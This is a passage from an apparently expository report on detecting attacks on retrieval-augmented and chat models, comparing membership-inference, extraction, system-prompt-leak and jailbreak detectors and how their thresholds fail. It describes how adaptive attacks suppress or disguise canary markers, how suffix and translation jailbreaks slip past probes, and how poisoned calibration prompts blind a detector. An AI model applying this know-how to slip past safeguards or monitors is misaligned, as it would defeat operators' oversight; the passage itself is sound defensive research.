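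How far above is suspicious depends on the size of the collection, because the highest of 10,000 scores will usually exceed the highest of 100 even when nothing is wrong. The Gumbel distribution describes how the largest of many independent draws from a bell curve varies. Mirabel uses it to set a separate threshold for each query:

1. Compute the similarity between the query and each of the *n* documents.
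2. Set the highest score aside, and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the others.
3. Estimate the typical maximum as μ + σ√(2 ln *n*).
4. Add a margin of *c*σ/√(2 ln *n*), where *c* = −ln(−ln(1 − ρ)) and ρ is the intended rate of false alarms.
5. Flag the query if the score set aside in step 2 exceeds the total.

Suppose a collection has 10,000 documents and the scores for a query have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Since √(2 ln 10,000) is 4.29, the typical maximum is 0.40 + 0.05 × 4.29, or about 0.615. With ρ at 5%, *c* is 2.97 and the margin is 0.035, so the threshold is 0.65. Mirabel passes the query if its closest document scores 0.60, but if that document scores 0.80, Mirabel flags the query and identifies the document as the probable target.

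The 5% is only nominal. The formula in step 3 overestimates the typical maximum, and independent scores from a bell curve would exceed 0.65 in only about 0.3% of cases. Real queries exceed it far more often because a search component is supposed to find a document that closely matches the question.

Choi and colleagues tested Mirabel on NFCorpus, SCIDOCS and TREC-COVID, three public collections of medical and scientific texts. The table shows how often Mirabel and a GPT-4o judge flagged probes about documents in the collection. The rates for ordinary queries are derived from the team's reported accuracy and recall.

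| Queries | NFCorpus: Mirabel | NFCorpus: judge | SCIDOCS: Mirabel | SCIDOCS: judge | TREC-COVID: Mirabel | TREC-COVID: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S²-MIA | 100% | 96.0% | 99.2% | 97.4% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| MBA | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 98.6% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Interrogation Attack | 89.5% | 0.6% | 89.4% | 1.6% | 62.0% | 0% |
| Ordinary queries | 24.8% | 7.7% | 26.2% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

Mirabel caught most of the Interrogation Attack's questions, which the judge almost always missed. The questions' natural wording did not hide which document the attacker was targeting. But Mirabel also flagged about a quarter of the ordinary queries on two of the three collections. It flagged none on TREC-COVID, but that test included only 50 ordinary queries, so the true rate there could be as high as 6%.

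### Hiding the document instead of refusing

When Mirabel flags a query, the system drops the closest document from the search results and answers from the next ones on the list. It does not refuse the query. No operator could refuse a quarter of its users, and a refusal would also reveal that the target document is in the collection, because Mirabel is meant to flag a probe only when it is. With the document hidden, the system responds much as it would if it had never held the document.

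A random guess is right half the time. Hiding documents reduced the accuracy of the Interrogation Attack from 90% to 49% on NFCorpus, from 87% to 51% on SCIDOCS and from 76% to 58% on TREC-COVID. The drop on TREC-COVID is larger than a detection rate of 62% would suggest. Choi and colleagues explain that the probes Mirabel missed were not very close to their target document, so they were likely to fail anyway. MBA, the attack based on missing words, was still 64% accurate on TREC-COVID.

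To measure the downside for honest users, the team tested a system that searched a sample of Wikipedia with 200 questions from each of two public question sets. They compared Mirabel with differential privacy, which adds noise to the model's choice of words so that no single document can change the answer much.

| Defence | Natural Questions: correct answers | Natural Questions: answer in the top five passages | TriviaQA: correct answers | TriviaQA: answer in the top five passages |
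|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 22.2% | 73.0% | 57.5% |
| Mirabel | 25.3% | 17.2% | 70.0% | 51.5% |
| Differential privacy | 3.0% | – | 25.5% | – |

Mirabel lowered accuracy by two or three percentage points, far less than differential privacy did. The loss would probably be larger on a private collection. Even without a defence, the system answered correctly more often than its passages contained the answer, so the model must have answered some questions from general knowledge, which does not cover a company's rules on dismissal. An employee's question about those rules may well match one document far better than any other, and Mirabel would then hide the document the employee needs.

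### A second test of Mirabel and the judge

Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, introduced MEntA, another membership inference attack that asks natural questions but needs only five per document. For each of the same three collections, they ran 1,000 attack queries and 1,000 ordinary queries through Mirabel and a judge. The judge had the same instructions as Naseh and colleagues' judge but used a smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano.

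| Queries | NFCorpus: Mirabel | NFCorpus: judge | SCIDOCS: Mirabel | SCIDOCS: judge | TREC-COVID: Mirabel | TREC-COVID: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEntA | 73.8% | 6.1% | 99.1% | 26.3% | 45.4% | 5.8% |
| Interrogation Attack | 72.5% | 7.3% | 99.3% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 11.8% |
| Ordinary queries | 59.6% | 3.3% | 88.1% | 15.1% | 51.8% | 7.6% |

Neither detector would be much use against MEntA at these settings. Mirabel caught 99% of MEntA's queries on SCIDOCS, but it flagged nearly everything else too. On TREC-COVID, both detectors flagged ordinary queries more often than MEntA's. Mirabel did best on NFCorpus, where its TPR was about 14 percentage points above its FPR.

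Nguyen and colleagues attribute Mirabel's false alarms to honest users who ask about specific documents or return to the same topic. The first explanation is more convincing because Mirabel scores each query independently of earlier ones. The ordinary queries Nguyen and colleagues used are closely tied to particular documents, as many questions to a company's own collection would be.

Some of the difference between the two teams' results remains unexplained. Choi and colleagues' results imply an FPR of about 25% on NFCorpus and SCIDOCS, against 60% and 88% in the second test. The teams may have used different ordinary queries, and their standard search components used different models to turn text into vectors. Mirabel also caught at least 96% of MBA's queries in the first test but only 45% to 59% in the second. One possible reason is that the second sample included probes about missing documents,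 which Mirabel is supposed to let through. It also matters that MEntA's designers ran the second test, though the high FPR on SCIDOCS has little to do with how they built the attack.

Both teams set ρ at 5%. In the example with 10,000 documents, an operator who lowered ρ to 0.1% would raise the threshold from 0.65 to about 0.70, which would reduce false alarms but let more probes through. Nguyen and colleagues suggest watching the whole session instead. If the same document keeps coming up within a short time, the system could ask the user for stronger authentication or give shorter answers with fewer specific details.

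### Markers in the retrieved documents

*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CanaryRAG, which checks the answer for copied text. The idea comes from software security, where a program can keep a known value, called a canary, next to protected memory. If the value changes, something has overwritten memory it should not have touched.

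CanaryRAG inserts random strings at the start of sentences in the retrieved passages before the model receives them. An answer to an ordinary question doesn't need to include these markers, but a model that copies a passage usually copies them too. The system checks each part of the answer for markers before releasing it, and stops the answer if it finds one. Each check also covers the previous part, in case a marker is split between the two.

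An attacker who knows about the markers may try to keep them out of the answer or disguise the output so that the check misses them. CanaryRAG therefore runs a second, smaller model at the same time, giving it the user's query, a marked passage and an instruction to reproduce the markers. The second model normally reproduces them, so if it returns too few, the user's query has probably interfered, and CanaryRAG raises an alarm.

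| Attack | TPR, checking the answer only | TPR, with the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard extraction | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Adaptive: suppresses the markers | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Adaptive: disguises the output | 23.4% | 95.6% |

Both adaptive attacks were also designed to get past the second model. Its contribution is therefore large, although the defence's designers chose the attacks and ran them on only one system, a medical chatbot.

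CanaryRAG flagged between 0.08% and 0.15% of ordinary queries on three systems. That is much lower than Mirabel's rate, but if one query in 10,000 is an attack, only about 6% of alarms come from attacks at the 0.15% rate. Xie and colleagues propose blocking a user only after several alarms. If false alarms are independent, someone who sends 100 ordinary queries has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing three or more at that same rate.

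False positives would not be independent for a lawyer who regularly asks for the exact text of clauses, since every copied sentence could include a marker. The measured false positive rate is therefore a poor guide for a service whose users often need exact wording from confidential documents. Xie and colleagues argue that legitimate quotation mostly concerns public texts that need no protection.

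To measure how much text an attacker could recover, the team also ran two attacks, with up to 1,500 attempts each, on collections of 500 passages. A passage counted as recovered only if the output was close to it in both wording and meaning. The attacks recovered between 50% and 97% of the passages without a defence, and between 0.2% and 8.8% with CanaryRAG, even though the system never banned the attacker. Running the second model nearly doubled the computation but hardly delayed the answers, because both models ran at the same time.

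These checks don't detect a yes-or-no question about a fact in a document. The answer "yes" contains no marker, and a normal question doesn't cause the second model to withhold the markers, so neither check flags it. The same reasoning applies to IKEA, the attack that collects paraphrased answers to benign questions. Xie and colleagues exclude membership inference from their aims and consider fact-by-fact questioning too inefficient for copying a whole collection. That is reasonable for a publisher protecting the text of its books, but a psychiatric clinic could reveal a patient's secret in a few one-word answers.

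### Links between a user's queries

AdvGuard protects system prompts, not document collections. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) present it in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*. It reads only the user's queries, in four steps:

1. A text classifier scores each query for signs that the user wants the system prompt, and AdvGuard blocks any query that scores above 0.8.
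2. AdvGuard links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if they are similar enough. A set of 10,000 benign queries determines how similar that is.
3. It adds up the similarities within each group of linked queries and uses a statistical test for outliers to find groups with unusually high totals.
4. A small neural network examines the links in those groups and decides whether they look like an attack. If so, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

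If each link is 0.8, the 29 links joining thirty queries add up to 23.2, while the two links joining three related questions add up to 1.6. A high total alone is weak evidence, because someone revising an essay also sends many similar requests. The neural network therefore uses the arrangement of the links, such as whether they form a chain or all lead back to one central query.

Nayan and colleagues mixed four kinds of attack with five sets of benign prompts, at a ratio of one adversarial query to nine benign ones. They compared AdvGuard with Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and LLM Guard, an open-source filter. The ranges in the table show results across the five benign sets.

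| | Prompt Guard 2 | LLM Guard | AdvGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR: repeated paraphrasing | 95–97% | 92–96% | 91–100% |
| TPR: PromptFuzz, which mutates known prompts | 91–95% | 93–95% | 93–100% |
| TPR: LeakAgent, an AI agent trained to extract prompts | 35% | 71–72% | 94–100% |
| TPR: PLeak, which optimises its queries | 57% | 77–78% | 94–99% |
| FPR: all tests | 3–13% | 1–7% | 0–3% |

AdvGuard's main advantage is on LeakAgent and PLeak. Each step's contribution is clearest in a test with benign conversations from WildChat. The text classifier alone caught 69% of the attacks, with a false positive rate of 18.3%. Adding the links and the outlier test raised the share caught to 100% and cut the false positive rate to 6.7%, and the neural network reduced it further to 3.2%.

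The ratio of one hostile query to nine benign ones makes these results look more useful than they would be in practice. On WildChat mixed with all four kinds of attack, AdvGuard had a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 3.4%, so about three-quarters of its alarms were correct. With the same error rates and one hostile query in 10,000, only about 0.3% of its alarms would be correct. The conversations in the three multi-turn datasets also average only about 4 to 12 turns, so they provide little evidence about honest users who send dozens of related queries, such as a novelist working on one chapter all afternoon.

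AdvGuard needs a fairly long query history before the links between queries help. In one test, it caught 45% of attack queries when it judged them in groups of five, 62% in groups of ten, and 98% in groups of thirty. So it waits for thirty linked queries and relies on the text classifier until then. In a separate test on other collections of attacks, the classifier caught at least 95% of hostile queries, but many of these openly asked for the system prompt. A series of five natural questions, like MEntA's for one document, would end long before AdvGuard began using the links.

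Nayan and colleagues also placed AdvGuard between a model and two attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent, which revise their queries after each response, including refusals. Without a defence, the attacks recovered the exact system prompt in 73% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. With AdvGuard, they did so in at most 1%. However, neither attack was designed to avoid the links that AdvGuard looks for. The researchers also exclude attackers who spread their queries over several accounts, though they argue that this would make an attack less efficient.

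It is unclear how well AdvGuard would work on document collections. Thirty questions about one document would probably form a linked group, but the neural network was trained on attacks on system prompts. When the team tried AdvGuard on jailbreaks, its false positive rate rose to 10.1%.

### How rarely studies test determined attackers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, surveyed 118 studies of defences for RAG systems, including the one on Mirabel. Only 11 of the studies (9%) let the attacker send several queries and adjust them based on the answers. Another 51 allowed a single query, and 25 involved no interactive querying. Yet 108 of the 118 reported that their defence improved protection. Liu and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence that the problem is nearly solved, since researchers mostly tested their own defences under lenient conditions.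 The most common test collections were also general question sets with little sensitive material.

The paper's experiment shows how much can be missed by looking at a single query. A filter removed any run of eight words that matched a protected source, and with this filter no answer copied twenty or more tokens in a row. An attacker recovered 3% of the hidden facts from a system running Qwen3-8B after one query, and 48% (plus or minus about 12 percentage points) after three queries, each adapted to the previous answers.

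Only 16 studies (14%) considered attacks by authorized users. Liu and colleagues see subscribers as the greatest risk to licensed collections, because they are allowed to search the material but not copy it. Access controls do not stop subscribers from retrieving documents they have permission to retrieve, so the operator has to limit what the answers reveal or how much one subscriber can collect.

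## Jailbreak detection rates compared across attack families

Two teams that tested Mirabel measured very different false positive rates (FPRs), and jailbreak detection rates depend just as much on the test. Detectors are comparable only if researchers run them against the same attacks, at the same FPR on the same benign prompts.

In November 2026, Tehabsim and colleagues compared the detection rates of five jailbreak detectors across twelve attack families. Four of the detectors (MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe) use signals from inside the model, while windowed perplexity uses only the text. They tested each detector on four open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. Some of the attacks add a suffix to a harmful request, one translates it into Zulu, and others wrap it in a template, break up its wording or have another language model rephrase it. All the prompts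 came from published collections, and none were tailored to the detectors.

### Thresholds set on the wrong prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested researchers' usual assumption that a threshold set on one sample of benign prompts will give the same FPR elsewhere. They set each threshold to flag 5% of a sample of 200 prompts like those in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the same thresholds to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, all written by real users. The table shows the share flagged.

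| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On prompts from WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% budget. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which caught less than 4% of the attacks at that threshold. MTK exceeded the budget by a factor of two to five.

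The main cause of the excess appears to be that real users' prompts score higher than tidy instructions like Dolly's. MTK and the linear probe also had other Dolly prompts among their benign examples, which made Dolly prompts score as especially normal. Chance accounts for some of the excess, because 200 prompts fix a threshold only roughly, but the team calculated that this would explain an FPR of up to about 9%, and most of the results are higher. MTK's FPR was also lower when the team set its threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, so sample size is not the main cause. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

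The same mistake inflates detection rates. With the Dolly threshold, MTK on Llama-2 caught 96.5% of attacks, averaged over the twelve families. With a threshold set on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, the FPR on other ToxicChat prompts was 5.4% and the average detection rate fell to 57.0%. Quoting the 96.5% alongside an FPR of 5% would combine results from two different thresholds or two different kinds of user. Thresholds set on ToxicChat or WildChat transferred to the other dataset better than Dolly thresholds did, but not exactly, so an operator needs to set the threshold on its own traffic.

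### An AUROC of 0.94 with a TPR of 11%

Averages over twelve families hide large differences between them. The next table shows MTK's AUROC and TPR for five families, with thresholds set on ToxicChat for an FPR of 5%.

| Attack | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (suffix) | 0.94, 11% | 0.92, 0.2% | 0.98, 100% | 0.85, 3% |
| Zulu (translation) | 0.90, 3% | 0.98, 75% | 0.96, 69% | 0.87, 11% |
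| AutoDAN (template) | 0.97, 94% | 0.98, 96% | 0.93, 11% | 0.96, 74% |
| DrAttack (broken-up wording) | 0.92, 58% | 0.96, 86% | 0.93, 12% | 0.96, 79% |
| PAIR (rewriting by another model) | 0.94, 77% | 0.96, 83% | 0.98, 91% | 0.94, 73% |

On Llama-2, SAA and PAIR have nearly the same AUROC, but MTK catches only 11% of SAA prompts, compared with 77% of PAIR prompts. Most of the SAA prompts score just below the threshold. MTK's detection rate for SAA rises from 11.4% at an FPR of 5.4% to 100% at an FPR of 7.6%, which adds only 11 false positives among 500 benign prompts.

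If benign and adversarial scores both followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.94 would give a TPR of about 72% at an FPR of 5%, much higher than the reported rate.

A slightly looser threshold would thus fix the low detection rate for SAA on Llama-2. HiddenDetect on Llama-3 needs a new score instead. Its AUROC for SAA is 0.09, so SAA prompts nearly always score below benign ones, and no reasonable threshold would help. The TPRs alone, 11% and 0%, would not show this difference.

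The 500 SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues also combined the attack with 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of the resulting prompts on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the suffix, it caught 93.5% and 96.9% of the same requests, so the suffix accounts for most of the missed detections. Windowed perplexity, the simplest of the five detectors, caught every SAA prompt on three models at a nominal FPR of 1%. But its average TPR over all families was at most 25%, even at a nominal FPR of 5%.

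A detector with a high AUROC can also perform badly if its threshold is poorly set. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested two injection detectors as released. The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.92 on one benchmark but flagged 89% of the clean texts. Attention Tracker, which looks for shifts in a model's attention from the operator's instruction to an injected one, had an AUROC of 1.00 on another benchmark but missed 69% of the attacks. It raised no false alarms there, so a lower threshold would have caught far more attacks.

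### Detection at a 1% false-positive rate

An FPR of 5% is too high for a filter that refuses users outright, so Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the comparison with thresholds set for 1%. The table gives the average TPR over the twelve attack families at each FPR.

| Detector | Llama-2: 1%, 5% | Llama-3: 1%, 5% | Mistral: 1%, 5% | Vicuna: 1%, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5%, 57.0% | 17.4%, 74.2% | 16.0%, 60.8% | 36.9%, 55.4% |
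| GradSafe | 22.0%, 69.7% | 20.0%, 64.6% | 17.8%, 35.0% | 21.3%, 41.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9%, 48.8% | 1.2%, 8.5% | 0.8%, 9.4% | 26.8%, 52.9% |
| Linear probe | 36.3%, 70.5% | 41.6%, 68.3% | 28.6%, 50.6% | 18.8%, 40.3% |
| Windowed perplexity | 17.1%, 25.2% | 16.0%, 23.3% | 12.3%, 21.3% | 8.5%, 12.1% |

At a 1% false positive rate, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest average AUROC, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks at that rate. The few highest-scoring benign prompts determine the threshold, so if some of them were jailbreaks that the labellers missed, the threshold would be too high and the detectors would look worse than they are.

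The 1% is also only nominal. On the 500 prompts held back for testing, the internal detectors' FPRs ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%.

The averages also need careful reading because they weight all twelve attack families equally, regardless of size. Three of the families use the same persuasion method, with a different language model writing the prompts for each. Together these three contain 100 prompts, while most of the others have 500 each, so those 100 prompts determine a quarter of the average. Tehabsim and colleagues add that the table does not rank the detectors, because they had to adapt HiddenDetect and, on every model except Llama-2, GradSafe.

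### Better coverage of one attack at the expense of others

An operator whose detector misses SAA might add SAA prompts to its examples of attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues tried this with MTK. They replaced 200 of its 800 harmful references with prompts resembling SAA, refitted the detector and reset the threshold for an FPR of 5%. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They averaged each result over three sets of references.

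| Model | SAA: control | SAA: with SAA-like references | Other families: control | Other families: with SAA-like references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

With the new references, MTK went from missing nearly every SAA prompt to catching them all on Llama-3 and Vicuna, but its average TPR for the other eleven families dropped by six or seven percentage points. On Llama-2, SAA detection improved with no loss on the other families compared with the control. On Mistral, SAA detection got worse and detection of the other families fell sharply. These side effects probably occur because new references change the scores of all prompts, including benign ones, which also moves the threshold.

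Even a random change of references can greatly affect MTK's detection rate. Across 50 configurations with randomly drawn references, and with the test prompts and the rest of the detector fixed, MTK's TPR for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3%. The 100% in the earlier table comes from the configuration that MTK's developers released. By average AUROC, the released configurations ranked first on three models and second on the fourth, so results from them alone probably overstate MTK's performance.

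### Public prompts and new ones

The attacks in these tests were public, so a detector's developers may have trained on them. Young's November 2025 comparison of ten guard models addresses this by using both 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Young reports detection rates of 54–91% across the public categories of attack and 3–50% across the new categories.

The first two columns below give Young's accuracy figures for the nine models with separate results. These figures exaggerate the difference between the public and new prompts, because 500 of the public prompts were benign but only ten of the new ones were. A filter that never flagged anything would be 38% accurate on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. The last two columns therefore use Young's totals to estimate the detection rate for harmful prompts alone. They are ranges because Young does not say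 how each model handled the ten new benign prompts.

| Guard model | Accuracy: public | Accuracy: new | Detection: public | Detection: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
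| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point accuracy gap disappears when only harmful prompts are counted, because the model missed most of them in both sets. Qwen3Guard's gap remains above 50 points. Young's view that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B is the best at handling new attacks is doubtful. The model let through 12.5% of all harmful prompts and correctly flagged 49.9%, so more than a third of its outputs on harmful prompts were evidently not readable as a verdict. Sometimes it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

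Young reports a margin of error of about 8 percentage points for the 145 new prompts, which is far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's gap. The choice of prompts is a bigger concern, because Young wrote them in styles that seemed likely to succeed, and more than half present the request as research or company business. One is a general question about protection against social engineering, which an honest employee might well ask, so a guard may be right to pass it. The new set also has only ten benign prompts, too few to show whether a guard that caught the disguised requests would also have flagged honest professional questions.

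It is plausible that the training data contained test prompts or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of injection detectors, considers it almost certain that the best-known public injection datasets are in the training data behind any modern detector built on a language model. It is less clear how much contamination raises the scores. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard that caught 99.6% of the attacks in one contaminated category. Removing that category lowered the guard's overall detection rate only from 80.6% to 78.4%, but it also changed the mix of attacks.

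*GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI's detector had a perfect F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on a test set that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on requests from JailbreakBench, a later benchmark. *GuardNet* treats this as evidence of memorization, but the detector looks for prompt injections, which plain harmful requests do not contain.

A detector can also do worse on new prompts even if it never trained on the old ones. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained linear probes on 18 datasets, then tested them on unseen prompts from the same datasets and on a dataset left out of training entirely. AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher (on a scale of 100) in the first test, although neither test used prompts from training. The probes had partly learned to recognise the datasets, whose prompts differ in style as well as in harmfulness. Young's new prompts also differ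 in style from the public ones, which could explain much of the gap in Young's results, and Young accepts that those results do not prove contamination. Under either explanation, detection rates on public prompts are poor predictors of detection rates on disguised requests.

### Natural wording and success

A natural-looking prompt does not necessarily succeed. In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a large collection of published attack methods against 20 models. They used the language model Qwen3-32B to measure the perplexity of the prompts sent to one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

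| Attack method | Perplexity | Success against GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| SeqAR | 4.18 | 25.0% |
| CodeAttack | 5.43 | 22.0% |
| DrAttack | 7.09 | 32.0% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11.88 | 0.5% |
| X-Teaming | 14.89 | 75.5% |
| Mousetrap | 17.01 | 97.5% |
| PAIR | 23.63 | 38.5% |
| FlipAttack | 412.15 | 13.5% |

Mousetrap's prompts had about four times the perplexity of SeqAR's but succeeded about four times as often. FlipAttack, which scrambles the text, did badly against GPT-5.2 but succeeded 68.5% of the time against the slightly older GPT-5.1. An attack's success depends on how the model responds to the method as well as on how the prompt reads.

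Neither column is a detection rate. The team calls a perplexity below 10 highly stealthy, but it did not measure the perplexity of benign prompts, so these results don't show how many honest users a filter would flag at that threshold.

Attack success and detection rates can also differ for a single guardrail. *HE-Guardrail* reports both for three guardrails protecting Llama-3, averaged over six attack families, as Wang and colleagues recommend in *SoK*.

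| Guardrail | Attacks blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Benign prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.0% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | 61.3% | 7.1% | 1.83% |
| GradSafe | 37.7% | 10.8% | 0.17% |
| JBShield | 23.0% | 11.0% | 0.06% |

JBShield blocked nearly a quarter of the attacks without reducing the number that succeeded, evidently because the model would not have given harmful answers to the blocked prompts anyway. Llama Guard reduced the success rate, but its detection rate varied widely between attack families. It let through 3.0% of the prompts from GCG, a suffix attack, and 98.5% of the conversations from ActorAttack, which works toward its goal over several turns.

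Llama Guard also blocked 33 of the 1,805 benign prompts, while JBShield blocked one, so the table does not prove that Llama Guard is the better detector. JBShield and GradSafe might catch more attacks if their thresholds allowed as many false positives as Llama Guard's. The benign prompts were also curated, and the ToxicChat results suggest that false positive rates on real traffic could be much higher.

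### Thresholds that drift after an update

A threshold set correctly on real traffic can stop working when the operator updates the underlying model, because the probe then reads different internal signals. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes on one version of a model, set the threshold for a false positive rate of 1%, and ran the same probes on the next version.

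The worst case was the update from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version, which raised the FPR from 1.01% to 15.12% but hardly changed the AUROC, from 0.917 to 0.911. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the prompts keep their order and the AUROC does not change, but more benign prompts exceed the old threshold. Real updates also change how widely the scores spread. Shire and Kim used the shift in the average benign score and the change in spread to reproduce the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases.

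Drift that makes a probe miss more attacks is more dangerous than drift that makes it flag more prompts, because users do not complain about missed attacks. After an update from one chat version of Mistral to the next, the probe's TPR fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

How often a model update more than doubles the false positive rate (FPR) depends on the update. It did so in eight of nine tests that mostly replaced a base model with its chat version. In nine other tests, which mostly updated models already trained to follow instructions, as an operator would be more likely to do, the FPR more than doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also differed in how the researchers formatted the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

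An operator can fix this with little effort by keeping 1,000 benign prompts, scoring them again after each update and resetting the threshold. In the first nine tests, this brought the average FPR back to within 2% of its target. The reset also showed that the update had not improved the probe in the worst case. The TPR had risen from 39.6% to 79.1% along with the false alarms, but it fell to 35.1% after the reset. The stored prompts need protection, because they determine the threshold. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold was so high that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

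### Disagreement about what counts as a jailbreak

Researchers usually use automated judges to decide which attacks worked, instead of reading thousands of answers themselves. The judges' errors affect attack success rates and any detection rate calculated only over successful attacks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two datasets.

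The best judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the answer covers each one. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of answers in one dataset and 95.2% in the other. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed on 85.5% of the 330 answers in the second dataset. Humans had labelled only 73 of those answers as successful jailbreaks. The judge's error rates imply that it counted 85, of which 30 were wrong, and missed 18 real ones. Its total is off by only 12 because the errors partly cancel, but they may not cancel when researchers compare two attacks or two filters.

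Some of the disagreement is about definitions. One judge accepts an incomplete or fictionalized answer if it makes progress towards the harmful goal, while another scores how specific and convincing the answer is. Mu counted partly successful answers as successes. Tehabsim and colleagues were much stricter. They read 40 answers that an automated judge from the HarmBench benchmark had classed as harmful, and found that only three contained harmful content someone could act on. They therefore define the true positive rate as the share of attack prompts flagged, whether or not the attack would have worked. This avoids the judge's errors, but it gives a detector full credit for flagging attacks that would have failed.

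Tests on published attacks also don't predict how well a detector will work against adaptive attackers. Jia and colleagues found that these attackers can greatly reduce a detector's measured detection rate.

### Reading a row of results

Publications often omit the figures needed for a comparison. *Gate AI* collected published results for competing injection detectors and found that F1 and recall were reported most often and the false positive rate (FPR) least often. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) lists three precautions in *Gate AI*'s method: fix one threshold at a low FPR, remove duplicate prompts across datasets, and test on datasets not used to set the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues also want researchers to report the source of the calibration prompts, the FPR on realistic traffic, the true positive rate (TPR) for each attack family, and results from several reference sets.

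Their own results for Llama-3 contain most of this. Suppose an operator is considering the linear probe and wants to know whether MTK would be better:

| | Linear probe | MTK |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.938 | 0.962 |
| Average TPR, 5% budget | 68.3% | 74.2% |
| Average TPR, 1% budget | 41.6% | 17.4% |
| Measured FPR, 5% budget | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Measured FPR, 1% budget | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| TPR for SAA, 5% budget | 0% | 0.2% |

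MTK has the higher AUROC and catches more attacks at the 5% false-alarm budget, but the probe catches more than twice as many as MTK at 1%. Which detector is better therefore depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept.

At the 1% budget, the measured FPRs of 0.4% and 0.6% come from two and three false alarms in 500 prompts. These are too few to tell the detectors apart, and the probe's true FPR could be as high as 1.4%. The benign prompts came from ToxicChat, so an operator with different users would have to measure the FPR again, and repeat the measurement after every model update.

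Both detectors also miss practically all SAA prompts, which is not visible in the averages. Windowed perplexity caught all of them on Llama-3 at the 1% budget, so adding it would help more against that attack than switching between the two internal detectors. MTK's figures come from a released configuration that ranked first by average AUROC among those tested on this model, so a typical set of references would probably do worse.

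Finally, the operator needs to estimate how common attacks are. If 100 prompts in a million are adversarial and the measured rates hold, the probe would catch about 42 of them and raise about 4,000 false alarms, while MTK would catch about 17 and raise about 6,000. Only about 1% of the probe's alarms would be for actual attacks, which is far too few to justify refusing users.

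## Harmful tasks split into ordinary requests

A jailbreak disguises a forbidden request, which a better detector can in principle find, but a harmful task split into ordinary requests may contain no forbidden request at all. Suppose a harmful task needs three parts, A, B and C, and that 100 honest users and one attacker ask for C in the same week. Even a filter that interpreted every request perfectly could not identify which of the 101 users meant to combine C with A and B.

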